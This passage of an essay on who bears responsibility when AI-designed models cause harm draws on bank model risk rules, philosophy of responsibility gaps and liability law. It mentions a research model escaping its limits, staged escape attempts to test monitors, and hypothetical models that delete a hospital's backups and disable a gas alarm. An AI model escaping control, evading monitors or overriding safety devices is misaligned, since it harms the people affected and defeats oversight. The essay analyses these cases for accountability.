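AI developers could easily adopt the inventories and validators that banks use. A developer could list its 400 graders with the names of the people who had studied each one, and its design authority could act as the validator. Banks can also tolerate models they don't fully follow because they can withdraw a model, cap their exposure to it, and compare its forecasts with what happened.

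Withdrawal is the easiest of these for a developer, at least at first. JPMorgan dropped its new model and returned to the old one, and OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research model in 35 seconds. A developer can also close access to a model that runs on its own servers, although customers may have come to depend on it. But it can't recall weights that others have downloaded or stolen, and switching a model off doesn't remove its influence from later models. Similarly, soon after TSB moved its data, it had practically no way back to the Lloyds systems.

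Caps on a model's use are weaker for a developer than for a bank. A bank can decide that a new model may be used for only $50 million of loans, which limits its loss to about $50 million even if no borrower repays anything. It can also hold extra capital in case the model is wrong. A developer can limit how many customers use a model, what tools it has and which networks it can reach. These limits are worth having, but they limit harm only while the model stays within them, and OpenAI's research model broke out of its limits in July 2026. That escape also harmed another company, whereas a bank's losses fall first on its own shareholders.

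JPMorgan's cap depended on the new model's own estimate of risk, so when the model was wrong, the cap was wrong too. A limit on the size of the positions would not have had this fault. This suggests that an AI developer shouldn't rely only on a limit that takes effect when an AI monitor raises an alarm, if the systems being monitored helped to build the monitor. The developer could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, such as physically disconnecting the systems from the internet.

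A developer most clearly lacks a way to back-test claims about the worst outcomes, though it can back-test ordinary ones. If the safety case predicts that the model will delete a test in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, the developer can check that against a few weeks of records. But Buhl and colleagues sketched a chatbot safety case in which the chance of a disaster is below one in ten million per year. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, a developer would have to run the system for about 30 million years without such a disaster. Banks have a milder version of this problem with financial crises, which are rare but have happened several times.

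The developer can test some of the claims that the safety case's main claim depends on. If the case relies on monitors catching 99% of escape attempts, engineers could stage 300 attempts. Monitors with a true catch rate of only 99% would catch all 300 about 5% of the time, so catching them all would be fairly good evidence that the rate is at least that high. But this calculation assumes that staged attempts resemble real ones, and a frontier model may recognise the test or find an escape route that the engineers didn't think of.

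In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC required bank staff to pay more attention to the limitations of any model the bank could not back-test properly. Senior management had to be fully informed of those limitations when using the model for decisions. If the same rule applied to the vice president's training run, she would have to be told in the safety case, before she signs, that nobody will be able to check its estimate of a catastrophe against experience.

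## Whether anyone is responsible: responsibility gaps and many hands

The PRA could fine Carlos Abarca because he skipped checks he could have made. It is harder to say who is responsible when everyone makes the checks and the system does harm anyway.

Suppose an AI system designs the whole training pipeline for its successor, in twenty parts. A different reviewer studies and approves each part, and an executive signs the safety case. Three months after release, the new model deletes a hospital's backup records while freeing up disk space. Investigators find the cause in part nine, a set of training environments that rewarded the model for freeing space and never penalised it for deleting files people still needed. The reviewer for that part had studied the environments conscientiously but missed the problem.

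Each reviewer was 95% likely to be right, which is good for difficult technical work. But if their mistakes were independent, the chance that all twenty were right was only about 36% (0.95^20). So there was about a 64% chance that at least one of them had approved something unsound, although none of them was careless. Is the executive, or anyone else, responsible for the lost records?

### Matthias's argument that nobody is

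Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, gave the argument that started the modern debate in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a situation in which harm occurs and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to bring about something else.
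2. The people who make and operate a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So they aren't responsible for what it does there.
4. Nobody else had more control than they did.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias supports premise 1 with the example of a candle. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nothing you knew about candles let you control an explosion. He thinks that a manufacturer who explains in an operating manual what a machine will do similarly transfers control of it, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

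For premise 2, Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves a businessman stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. They used to write every line and could check it. With a neural network, they can only test the result. With genetic programming, in which software breeds and selects other programs, machine-written code comes between the programmer and the product. An AI system that designs its successor's pipeline takes this loss of control much further than any system Matthias could have studied in 2004.

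One difference from the lift case counts against the executive. The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, whereas a developer can freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Her company could therefore have tested the exact network the hospital was going to use, even if the tests would have missed a good deal.

The more serious problem with premise 2 is the phrase "in a particular situation". The executive couldn't have predicted that the model would delete this hospital's records, but she could have worked out the 64%. Matthias considers a reply of this kind in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. He seems to dismiss the reply too quickly, because someone who throws bricks off a roof can't predict which brick will hit a passer-by but knows enough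 about the risk that he should stop.

In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it hadn't properly advertised the dangers. He treats this as a separate issue, but for a signatory it is almost the whole issue, because her job is to release the model. On Matthias's view, the executive isn't responsible for the deletion, though she may be responsible for failing to warn the hospital.

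### Sparrow's version, from war

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Someone ought to stand trial for this, and he considers who it could be.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns will also make choices they never intended, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Putting the machine on trial makes no sense unless it can suffer, since otherwise nothing we did to it would be a punishment. The remaining candidate is the commanding officer, who accepted a risk when she sent the aircraft out, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this is enough to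 hold her responsible if the weapon is merely inaccurate. But he thinks blaming her becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses its own targets. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control but too young to bear the responsibility.

Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws to them. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

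The executive is in the officer's position. We could make her answer for the lost records, but Sparrow would presumably call that unfair, because an AI system made the decisive choice in part nine. Pointing out that a human made the final decision would not help much. Sparrow discusses a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. If the computer is wrong, Sparrow doubts that we can simply hold the pilot responsible. An executive who reads an AI-written summary of the pipeline depends on the machine in much the same way.

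It is not obvious, though, that the officer's responsibility should depend so much on whether the weapon chooses its target. If her attack has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong people, she takes the same risk with their lives whether the wind or the aircraft's decision would cause the error. When a human soldier commits a crime, we may blame his officer less because we can blame the soldier. Sparrow argues that we can't blame the machine, so it is unclear why we should blame the officer less.

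### When twenty people each do a small part

These arguments would apply even if one person had done everything. An engineer who built the AI system, reviewed all twenty parts and signed the safety case might still have been unable to predict the deletion.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed, and it can arise without AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. As the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish summarises Nissenbaum's account in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), many hands is one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy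 machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. So many people had worked on the machine, from programmers to company executives, that it was hard to tell who was responsible.

Philosophers disagree about how responsibility gaps relate to the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat many hands as one cause of the gaps and observe that bureaucracies and companies produced them before machines could learn. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, reserves the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody is responsible because the machine acted autonomously.

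The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If nobody could have known about the flaw in part nine, reorganising the reviewers would not have helped. But perhaps the ninth reviewer noticed that the environments never penalised deletion and assumed that part twelve would teach the model to ask first, while the twelfth reviewer assumed that part nine had dealt with it. Each approved something that was sound on his own assumptions, and a single conversation between them would have exposed the problem. The 36% figure leaves out failures of this kind, so if anything it is optimistic.

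Nobody can reasonably blame any one of the twenty reviewers for the 64%. Each did a twentieth of the job to a decent standard. But someone decided that one review of each part was enough. If a second, independent reviewer had checked every part, and a flaw got through only if both reviewers missed it, each part would have had a 0.25% chance of a wrong approval. All twenty approvals would then have been right about 95% of the time.

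The executive could have seen this by multiplying, without understanding anything about training environments. She would have needed to know how often her reviewers are wrong. Her company may never have measured that, but it could have done so by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers caught. She is also the only one of the 21 people whose job was to look at the whole.

A wrong approval may do no harm. If one in a hundred caused serious harm, the chance of serious harm from this source would be about 1%. That might be tolerable if the harm were a lost set of backups, but it would be outrageous if it were a thousand deaths.

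### Four kinds of responsibility, and which of them a signature can supply

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that much of this debate is partial because "responsibility" covers at least four different things, and AI can open a gap in each. In the hospital's case they are:

- Culpability. Someone deserves blame for doing wrong, given what she intended, knew or could control. Did the executive do anything wrong?
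- Moral accountability. People have a duty to explain their reasons and actions to one another. The hospital's director rings the executive and asks why she released the model.
- Public accountability. Public agents have to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. If the hospital is a public one, its managers may have to tell a parliamentary committee why they bought a system whose behaviour they can't explain.
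- Active responsibility. This is the duty to prevent harm and to promote goals that society shares, and it applies before anything has gone wrong. Did the executive try to find out how reliable the reviews were?

Signing a form doesn't make an executive culpable if she did nothing wrong in releasing the model. If she released it recklessly, she would be just as guilty without signing. Her signature may still help to prove what she knew and decided.

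It does more for moral accountability, because the hospital's director then knows whom to call. The executive can explain why she trusted twenty reviewers but not why the AI system designed part nine as it did, and the director may reasonably want to know both.

Public accountability also requires a forum with the power to question her. She works for a private company, so a parliamentary committee or a regulator may have no right to demand answers from her, even if they know her name from her signature.

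A signature could do the most good for active responsibility, provided the signer knows months in advance that she will have to sign. She then has a reason to ask how often the reviewers are wrong while there is still time to hire more of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't realise they have an obligation from people who realise it but lack the ability or motivation to meet it. Someone who has to sign will find it difficult to overlook her obligation, and she will probably have some motivation to meet it. To be able to meet it, she also needs information, resources and the power to stop the work, all of which a duty holder should have.

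### Doubts about whether there is a gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues against both pessimists, who would scale back or ban AI because of the gap, and optimists, who hope to bridge it. If he is right, the executive's case calls for the ordinary practice of asking people to answer for what they do, even though the product is unusual.

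Königs is more cautious than the deniers he is often grouped with. He grants that gaps may exist but complains that nobody has said when. His main example is an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly responsible because she was negligent. So a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then asks what behaviour would be blameless if it led an autonomous machine to cause damage, but blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause the same damage. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow has a clear answer.

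He also argues that gaps of this limited kind would matter very little. We could still fairly blame careless developers, so they would keep their reason to be careful. This responds to the worry that developers will stop taking care if nobody can fairly blame them.

Königs would therefore ask whether the executive took due care. If she did, she is blameless, and we needn't worry that nobody else is to blame. If she could easily have added a second set of reviewers but didn't, she was careless, so there is no responsibility gap.

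The incentive Königs describes works only if other people can tell a careful executive from a careless one. When a bridge falls down, engineers can usually say whether the design met the standards of the day. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges and buildings. We accept that a building may collapse without anyone being culpable, as long as everybody took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that leaving the question to the engineers would let them judge themselves. If no one can say how many reviewers a pipeline needs, a lazy executive can claim to have been careful, and her incentive to be careful is weaker than Königs supposes.

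In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener goes further and thinks there is too much responsibility. He starts from a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would think him callous if he said that the death had nothing to do with him. If the parents ask him what happened, he owes them an answer. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault.

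Many people meet this condition when a complicated AI system does harm. Kiener's list for a self-driving car includes engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users. Each person does not become less answerable as the number grows. Two people can each be fully answerable for the same death, although a person who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to explain.

On this view, the ninth reviewer and the executive are both answerable, and whoever designed the review process probably is too. This is compatible with much of what Matthias says, because a dozen people can owe the hospital an explanation even if nobody is to blame. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is coping with so many answerable people. The hospital's director could spend a month calling them, and each might say they did their best. A signature helps a little because it settles who has to answer first.

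### Going back to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have no real control over his car when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person who lacked control or knowledge at the time of the harm may still be responsible because of an earlier choice.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider the manager of a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They think we can legitimately hold the manager culpable for that decision. This reverses Matthias's argument, in which ignorance of what the machine will do is an excuse. If you release the machine knowing that you are ignorant, your ignorance is part of what you did wrong.

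The executive knew that an AI system had designed the pipeline and that only one person had checked each part. On the tracing view, she may be responsible for the lost records because she released the model in that state. Whether she is depends partly on how much she should have foreseen. The drunk driver doesn't have to foresee which pedestrian he will hit, only that he might hit one. The executive didn't have to foresee the harm to the hospital, but she should have foreseen that a model with access to customers' files might destroy some. If the model had done something no one had imagined, it would be much harder to trace the harm back to her.

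Tracing may also lead to someone other than the executive. Suppose the board decided two years ago that AI systems would design every pipeline and that reviews would never take longer than a week, and the executive inherited both rules. The choice that mattered was then mostly the board's, even though her name is on the safety case.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also use "tracing" for a design rule. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person should both know enough about what the system can and can't do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for that action. In the hospital's case, the knowledge is split into twenty pieces among the reviewers, while the executive is the one who accepts being held responsible. However good its reviewers were, the company would break this rule unless it made sure that at least one person had enough of both the knowledge and the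 acceptance.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The executive might volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, but they think he overlooks the possibility that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines a related idea, that certain people could take on responsibility for harm caused by AI just by performing a speech act, roughly as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

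Something like this happens whenever a person accepts a role, as a British military duty holder does. She will have to answer for accidents she didn't personally cause, and because she agreed to this, she can't reasonably complain that it is unfair.

But there are limits to what a person can take on by agreeing to it. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, though he hasn't defaulted on a loan himself and it would be odd to call him dishonest. In the same way, the executive can take on the duty to explain what happened, apologise to the hospital and see that it gets compensation, but she can't make herself guilty of a mistake in part nine. If the company presented her to the public as the culprit, she would be taking the blame for someone else's mistake, even if she had agreed to it.

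Her acceptance must also be free and reasonably well informed. It is hardly voluntary if the chief executive hands her the form on the day of release and everyone knows that the last person who refused lost his job. And the public gains little from her accepting responsibility for whatever harm the model causes if she can do nothing to limit that harm.

### The moral crumple zone

All of these views assume that people will look for whoever is really responsible. Elish has studied how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall instead on a person who had little control over it, usually the nearest human operator. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

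One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the reactor running.

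Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features were switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver at the wheel may have been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber had chosen to test unsafe features on public roads, and that Arizona's authorities had allowed it to attract technology companies.

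Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, and the Uber driver's may have been a bad one. She objects that people stopped looking once they had found someone close to the accident. But hardly anyone blamed the technicians who operated the Therac-25. Elish thinks this was partly because investigators had spent months on the overdoses, and had identified the software as the cause, before the public heard of them. Investigators don't have that time when an accident is sudden and well publicised.

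If the loss of the hospital's records made the news, the ninth reviewer would be the nearest human to blame. His name is on part nine, and a reviewer missing a fatal flaw is an easy story to write. The executive's signature could protect him by drawing attention to the person who decided how many reviewers there would be. This advantage of having a senior person sign is easy to overlook if one considers only whether she understood the pipeline.

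It could also make her the crumple zone. The company might dismiss her, announce that it had dealt with the failure, and go on letting AI systems design pipelines with one reviewer for each part. We can tell whether she is taking the blame for her own decision or for someone else's by asking what would have happened if she had refused to sign. If the company would have delayed the release and paid for more reviewers, she had the control that Matthias's first premise requires, and it is fair to ask her why she didn't use it. If a colleague would have signed the same form instead, she had about as little control over the outcome as the Uber driver would have had if she had been holding the wheel of a car with no brakes.

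## When signing without understanding is blameworthy

If the hospital's director asks the executive why she didn't stop the release, she may answer that she didn't know anything was wrong. Her ignorance could clear her or be the worst thing about her conduct, depending on how it came about. Lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault that help determine which it is.

### Five grounds for holding someone liable

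Suppose that rats have contaminated the food in a warehouse. A court might hold the manager liable on any of these grounds, from the least blameworthy to the most:

- Strict liability. The rats got in, and he is liable whatever he knew and however careful he was.
- Negligence. He didn't know about the risk of rats, but he should have.
- Recklessness. He knew there was a substantial risk of rats and took it without a good reason.
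- Wilful blindness. He believed there were very probably rats and deliberately avoided finding out.
- Knowledge. He had seen them.

The main AI statutes penalise companies, and the laws below come from other industries. A signatory is unlikely to be charged under these laws, but they are useful as standards for judging her.

### The president who hadn't seen the rats

Acme Markets was an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to its president, John Park, about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found droppings in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would correct the problem. When the inspectors returned in March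 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating some of the food.

Park said at his trial that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the US Supreme Court restored it in *United States v. Park* (1975), by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to prove that he knew about the rats.

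This is close to strict liability, but a defendant can still argue that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, because the law doesn't require the impossible. Justice Stewart said that the majority was really describing negligence, though he dissented because he thought the judge had instructed the jury badly. The earlier warning Park received also counted against him. Mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so the Philadelphia letter had put him on notice that he couldn't rely on his system.

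Park could be held liable without understanding how rats got into the warehouse, as long as he had the power to remove them. The justices admitted that this standard was demanding, perhaps onerous, but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect everyone's health. One could say the same of people who choose to run frontier AI companies.

### Neglect and recklessness in British law

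Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, when a company commits a safety offence, a director or senior manager is also guilty if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. According to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, consent and connivance both imply that the manager knew the facts and made a decision based on them. Neglect can also cover facts that the manager ought to have known.

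In *Armour v Skeen*, for example, the Director of Roads for Strathclyde Regional Council was convicted after he failed to write a safety policy for his department, as the council had told him to. But in *R v Boal*, a case under a similar provision on fire safety, the appeal judges cleared the manager of a bookshop because he only ran it from day to day. They thought Parliament meant to catch people with "real authority" and not "underlings". The same reasoning would protect the reviewer of part nine.

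According to HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers*, directors can't escape a charge of neglect by organising the business so that problems never reach them. An executive who tells her staff to bring her only good news therefore can't use her ignorance of a problem as a defence.

Another British offence covers conduct closer to signing a safety case. Under the Companies Act 2006, if a board approves annual accounts that break the rules, a director commits an offence if she knew this, or was reckless about it, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A director who suspects that the accounts are wrong but approves them to meet a deadline can be guilty even if she never finds out what the mistake was.

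### Hiding the important fact from your own lawyer

In 1997 Pentalpha, a Hong Kong maker of home appliances, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its looks. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote Pentalpha a reassuring letter.

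In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Pentalpha, which SEB had sued, knew that it was encouraging other companies to infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices considered the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, too weak.

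Pentalpha met both conditions. Justice Alito could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. This was a civil patent case, but he took the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly all federal appeals courts already applied it.

The lawyer's letter didn't protect Pentalpha, because the company had made sure he couldn't reach a different conclusion. An executive would be doing something similar if she suspected a serious flaw in a training run, but asked the colleague who knew least about the run and didn't mention her suspicion.

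Justice Kennedy dissented, pointing out that someone can think a thing highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so, in which case they don't know it. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that it may depend on why the person stayed blind. That seems right, since a reviewer who avoids learning who wrote a safety case so that she won't go easy on a friend has a good reason for her ignorance, while an executive who stays ignorant to protect a launch date does not.

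### Certifying what you know to be false

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify that the company's financial reports fairly present its condition. Under the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

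The penalties for signing a false certification are severe, but prosecutors have to prove that the signer knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said that his subordinates had hidden the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

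An offence like this is harder to prove against someone who doesn't understand the accounts. If legislators copied it unchanged for AI safety cases, a signatory could protect herself by learning as little as possible. The doctrine of wilful blindness would close only part of this loophole, because it doesn't cover an executive who never became suspicious.

### How far a director may rely on experts

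The directors of Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres, approved its accounts on 6 September 2007. The accounts of its main business listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They also left out about US$1.75 billion of guarantees the group had given for another company's short-term debts. Neither Centro's accountants nor its auditor, PwC, noticed. The directors argued that they had set up proper processes, hired good people and relied on them.

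The directors lost *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* in the Federal Court of Australia in 2011. Justice Middleton called them intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that they had failed to take all reasonable steps. They had to read and understand the accounts before approving them. They already knew about the debts and guarantees, so a careful reading should have made them ask why the accounts didn't show these properly. The directors also said the information had got lost in a very large pile of board papers. Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* quotes the judge's reply that a board can control the information it receives, and that complexity and volume are no excuse when it comes to financial statements.

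Justice Middleton required less of directors than it seems, which is good news for anyone who has to sign a safety case of several thousand pages. He compared the case with one in New Zealand, where the directors of Feltex had also approved accounts with a mistake about debt. Feltex had recently switched to complicated new accounting standards and had hired Ernst & Young to help it comply. The New Zealand judge cleared the directors and said it was "utterly unrealistic" to expect them to have applied the standards themselves. Justice Middleton agreed that directors may rely on specialists for specialist work. Centro's directors needed to compare the accounts with what they already knew and ask a question, which they could have done without being accountants or even being sure that the accounts were wrong.

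A 2026 case suggests when it is safe to rely on others. The Australian regulator, ASIC, sued the former leaders of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over their handling of money laundering risks. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, the court found against the chief executive and the chief legal officer and cleared all seven non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the directors were entitled to rely on those two executives to tell them about serious risks. The executives hadn't done so, and some of the relevant facts were buried in appendices.

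*ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court later fined the chief executive A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. The chief legal officer had to pay A$400,000 and got a seven-year ban. According to Mondaq, the judge also said that directors now commonly use AI to prepare for meetings, and warned them not to let its summaries replace careful reading.

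Centro's directors knew the facts but didn't use them, whereas Star's directors never got a clear account of them. The distinction is sensible, but it gives a board some reason not to ask too many questions. American law deals with this by also making directors responsible for having a way to learn the facts.

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) that directors may be liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting on safety, or if they knowingly ignore a warning sign. Such claims are extremely difficult to bring, but the judge let this one proceed on both grounds. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and that the audit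 committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development until its grounding.

The judge was ruling on allegations and didn't find anyone liable. The case then settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. If a court took the same view of an AI company, directors who had never set up a way to hear about safety problems couldn't use their ignorance of those problems as a defense.

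### Blame for the ignorance, or for what led to it

Courts can penalise someone for not knowing what she should have known. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain why she deserves it.

Holly Smith set out the problem in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. He would have known better if he had read a recent article in his medical journal, but he hadn't bothered. When he treats the baby, he is doing his best. Smith calls his earlier failure to read the article a "benighting act" because it left him ignorant. The problem is whether he is to blame for injuring the baby or only for not reading the article. If only for not reading it, then a colleague who skipped the same article but never had such a patient is equally blameworthy. Many people find that hard to accept, but the alternative is to blame the doctor more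 because he was unlucky.

Gideon Rosen draws a more radical conclusion in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). Suppose an executive signs a safety case without asking about a weak point in it. Rosen would say that if she didn't realise this was wrong, she is to blame only if her ignorance was her own fault. It was her own fault only if it resulted from something wrong she did earlier, such as skipping a briefing. But she may not have realised that skipping the briefing was wrong either, and then she is to blame for skipping it only if that ignorance was also her own fault. Her blame must therefore trace back to a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. We can rarely be confident that there was such a moment, so Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that anyone is blameworthy.

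His critics deny that there has to be such a moment. William FitzPatrick (2008) argues that people are to blame for their ignorance if we could reasonably have expected them to do better and they failed through vices such as laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), describes a woman who forgets her dog in a hot car while dealing with a crisis at her children's school. She never chose to forget the dog, but most of us still hold her responsible.

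The critics' view is probably closer to how people judge each other. But for signatories the disagreement often doesn't matter, because even Rosen's demand is fairly easy to meet. A signatory learns in writing when she takes the job that she must read and question the safety case. If she signs it unread because she has a flight to catch, she knows as she signs that she is doing something wrong. A developer that gives its signatories clear duties therefore makes it easier to say when they are to blame.

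### One signatory in three versions

Suppose the vice president has to sign the safety case for another model. An AI system chose which of several million practice tasks the model would see and in what order, and it changed the mix every hour. The safety case claims that this did not teach the model to get around safeguards. Nobody at the company knows whether that is true. Engineers could study 400 graders in a few weeks, but no one has a method for answering this question, so more time wouldn't help.

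She signs. Months later, at a customer's chemical plant, the model switches off a gas alarm that keeps interrupting its task, and six workers are hurt. Investigators find that the mix of tasks had taught the model to do this, but they can establish that only because they now know what to look for.

The facts about the model are always the same, but what the vice president did before signing could vary:

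- She did not ask. She read a two-page summary and signed.
- She asked, and a colleague reassured her. The head of training said that his team had examined the mix and found nothing wrong, and he had always been reliable.
- She asked and learned that no one knows. The head of training told her so, and added that he couldn't think of any way to find out.

If she didn't ask, she was negligent, much like Centro's directors. Even if nobody had the answer, asking would have told her so, and she could then have decided what to do about it. If she kept quiet because she suspected what she would hear, her conduct begins to resemble Pentalpha's.

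If the head of training reassured her, she is probably not to blame for believing him. She would be to blame if she had reason to doubt him, as Park had reason to doubt his subordinates, or if he gave her no better grounds than SABIS gave Carlos Abarca. Otherwise most of the blame falls on the head of training, who told her something false about the point that mattered most. If an AI agent had given her the same assurance, it could not have shared the blame, so she would have needed better grounds for relying on it.

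If she learned that no one knows, she did everything a signatory can do to find out, so she was neither careless about asking nor wilfully blind. She didn't know that the model was dangerous, but she did know that the safety case contained a claim nobody could support. If she signed it with that claim still in it, she vouched for something she knew to be unfounded, which is close to what Sarbanes-Oxley punishes. She could easily have avoided this by having the claim replaced with a plain statement that nobody knows. The only remaining question would then be whether she should have approved the model at all.

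| Ground | She did not ask | A colleague reassured her | She learned that no one knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Yes | No, unless she had reason to doubt him | Not in asking, perhaps in signing |
| Recklessness | Only if she was aware of the risk | No, if she believed him | Yes, if the risk was substantial and she had no good reason to take it |
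| Wilful blindness | Only if she avoided an answer she expected | Only if she arranged to hear good news | No |
| Knowledge | No | No | That the claim had no support, but not that the model was dangerous |

*Park*'s version of strict liability would let her argue that she was powerless, but that argument wouldn't help her in any of the three columns, because she could have refused to sign.

### Whether signing is the fault when no one knows

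If a driver does 70 miles an hour in thick fog and hits someone, we blame him for his speed, not for failing to see through the fog. Similarly, the vice president may be to blame for going ahead despite her ignorance, though not for the ignorance itself. She could have said no without understanding the mix of tasks. And if a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe, as Buhl and colleagues insist, she shouldn't approve it when nobody knows whether it is.

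There is also a practical reason to hold her responsible. If "nobody could have known" were always an excuse, a company could improve its legal position by making its training pipeline harder to understand, for example by handing more of the design to AI systems and keeping fewer experts. Its executives could then ask questions in good faith, learn nothing, and be excused.

However, people often have to act without knowing what will happen. The first doctor to give a new drug to a person can't know what it will do, and we would have no new drugs if that were enough to condemn her. Not knowing whether the mix taught the model a dangerous habit is also different from having reason to think it probably did. The vice president might honestly have put the chance at one in a thousand. Refusing to sign might also have prevented the model from doing a great deal of good, and a less careful company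 may release a similar one next month.

The argument about a less careful company is the weakest of these, since any company can make it about any other. The comparison with the doctor is better, but the doctor starts with a small dose, tells the volunteers what is still unknown, and watches them closely so that she can stop the trial if necessary. The workers at the chemical plant hadn't volunteered, and nobody had told them that the model might tamper with their alarms.

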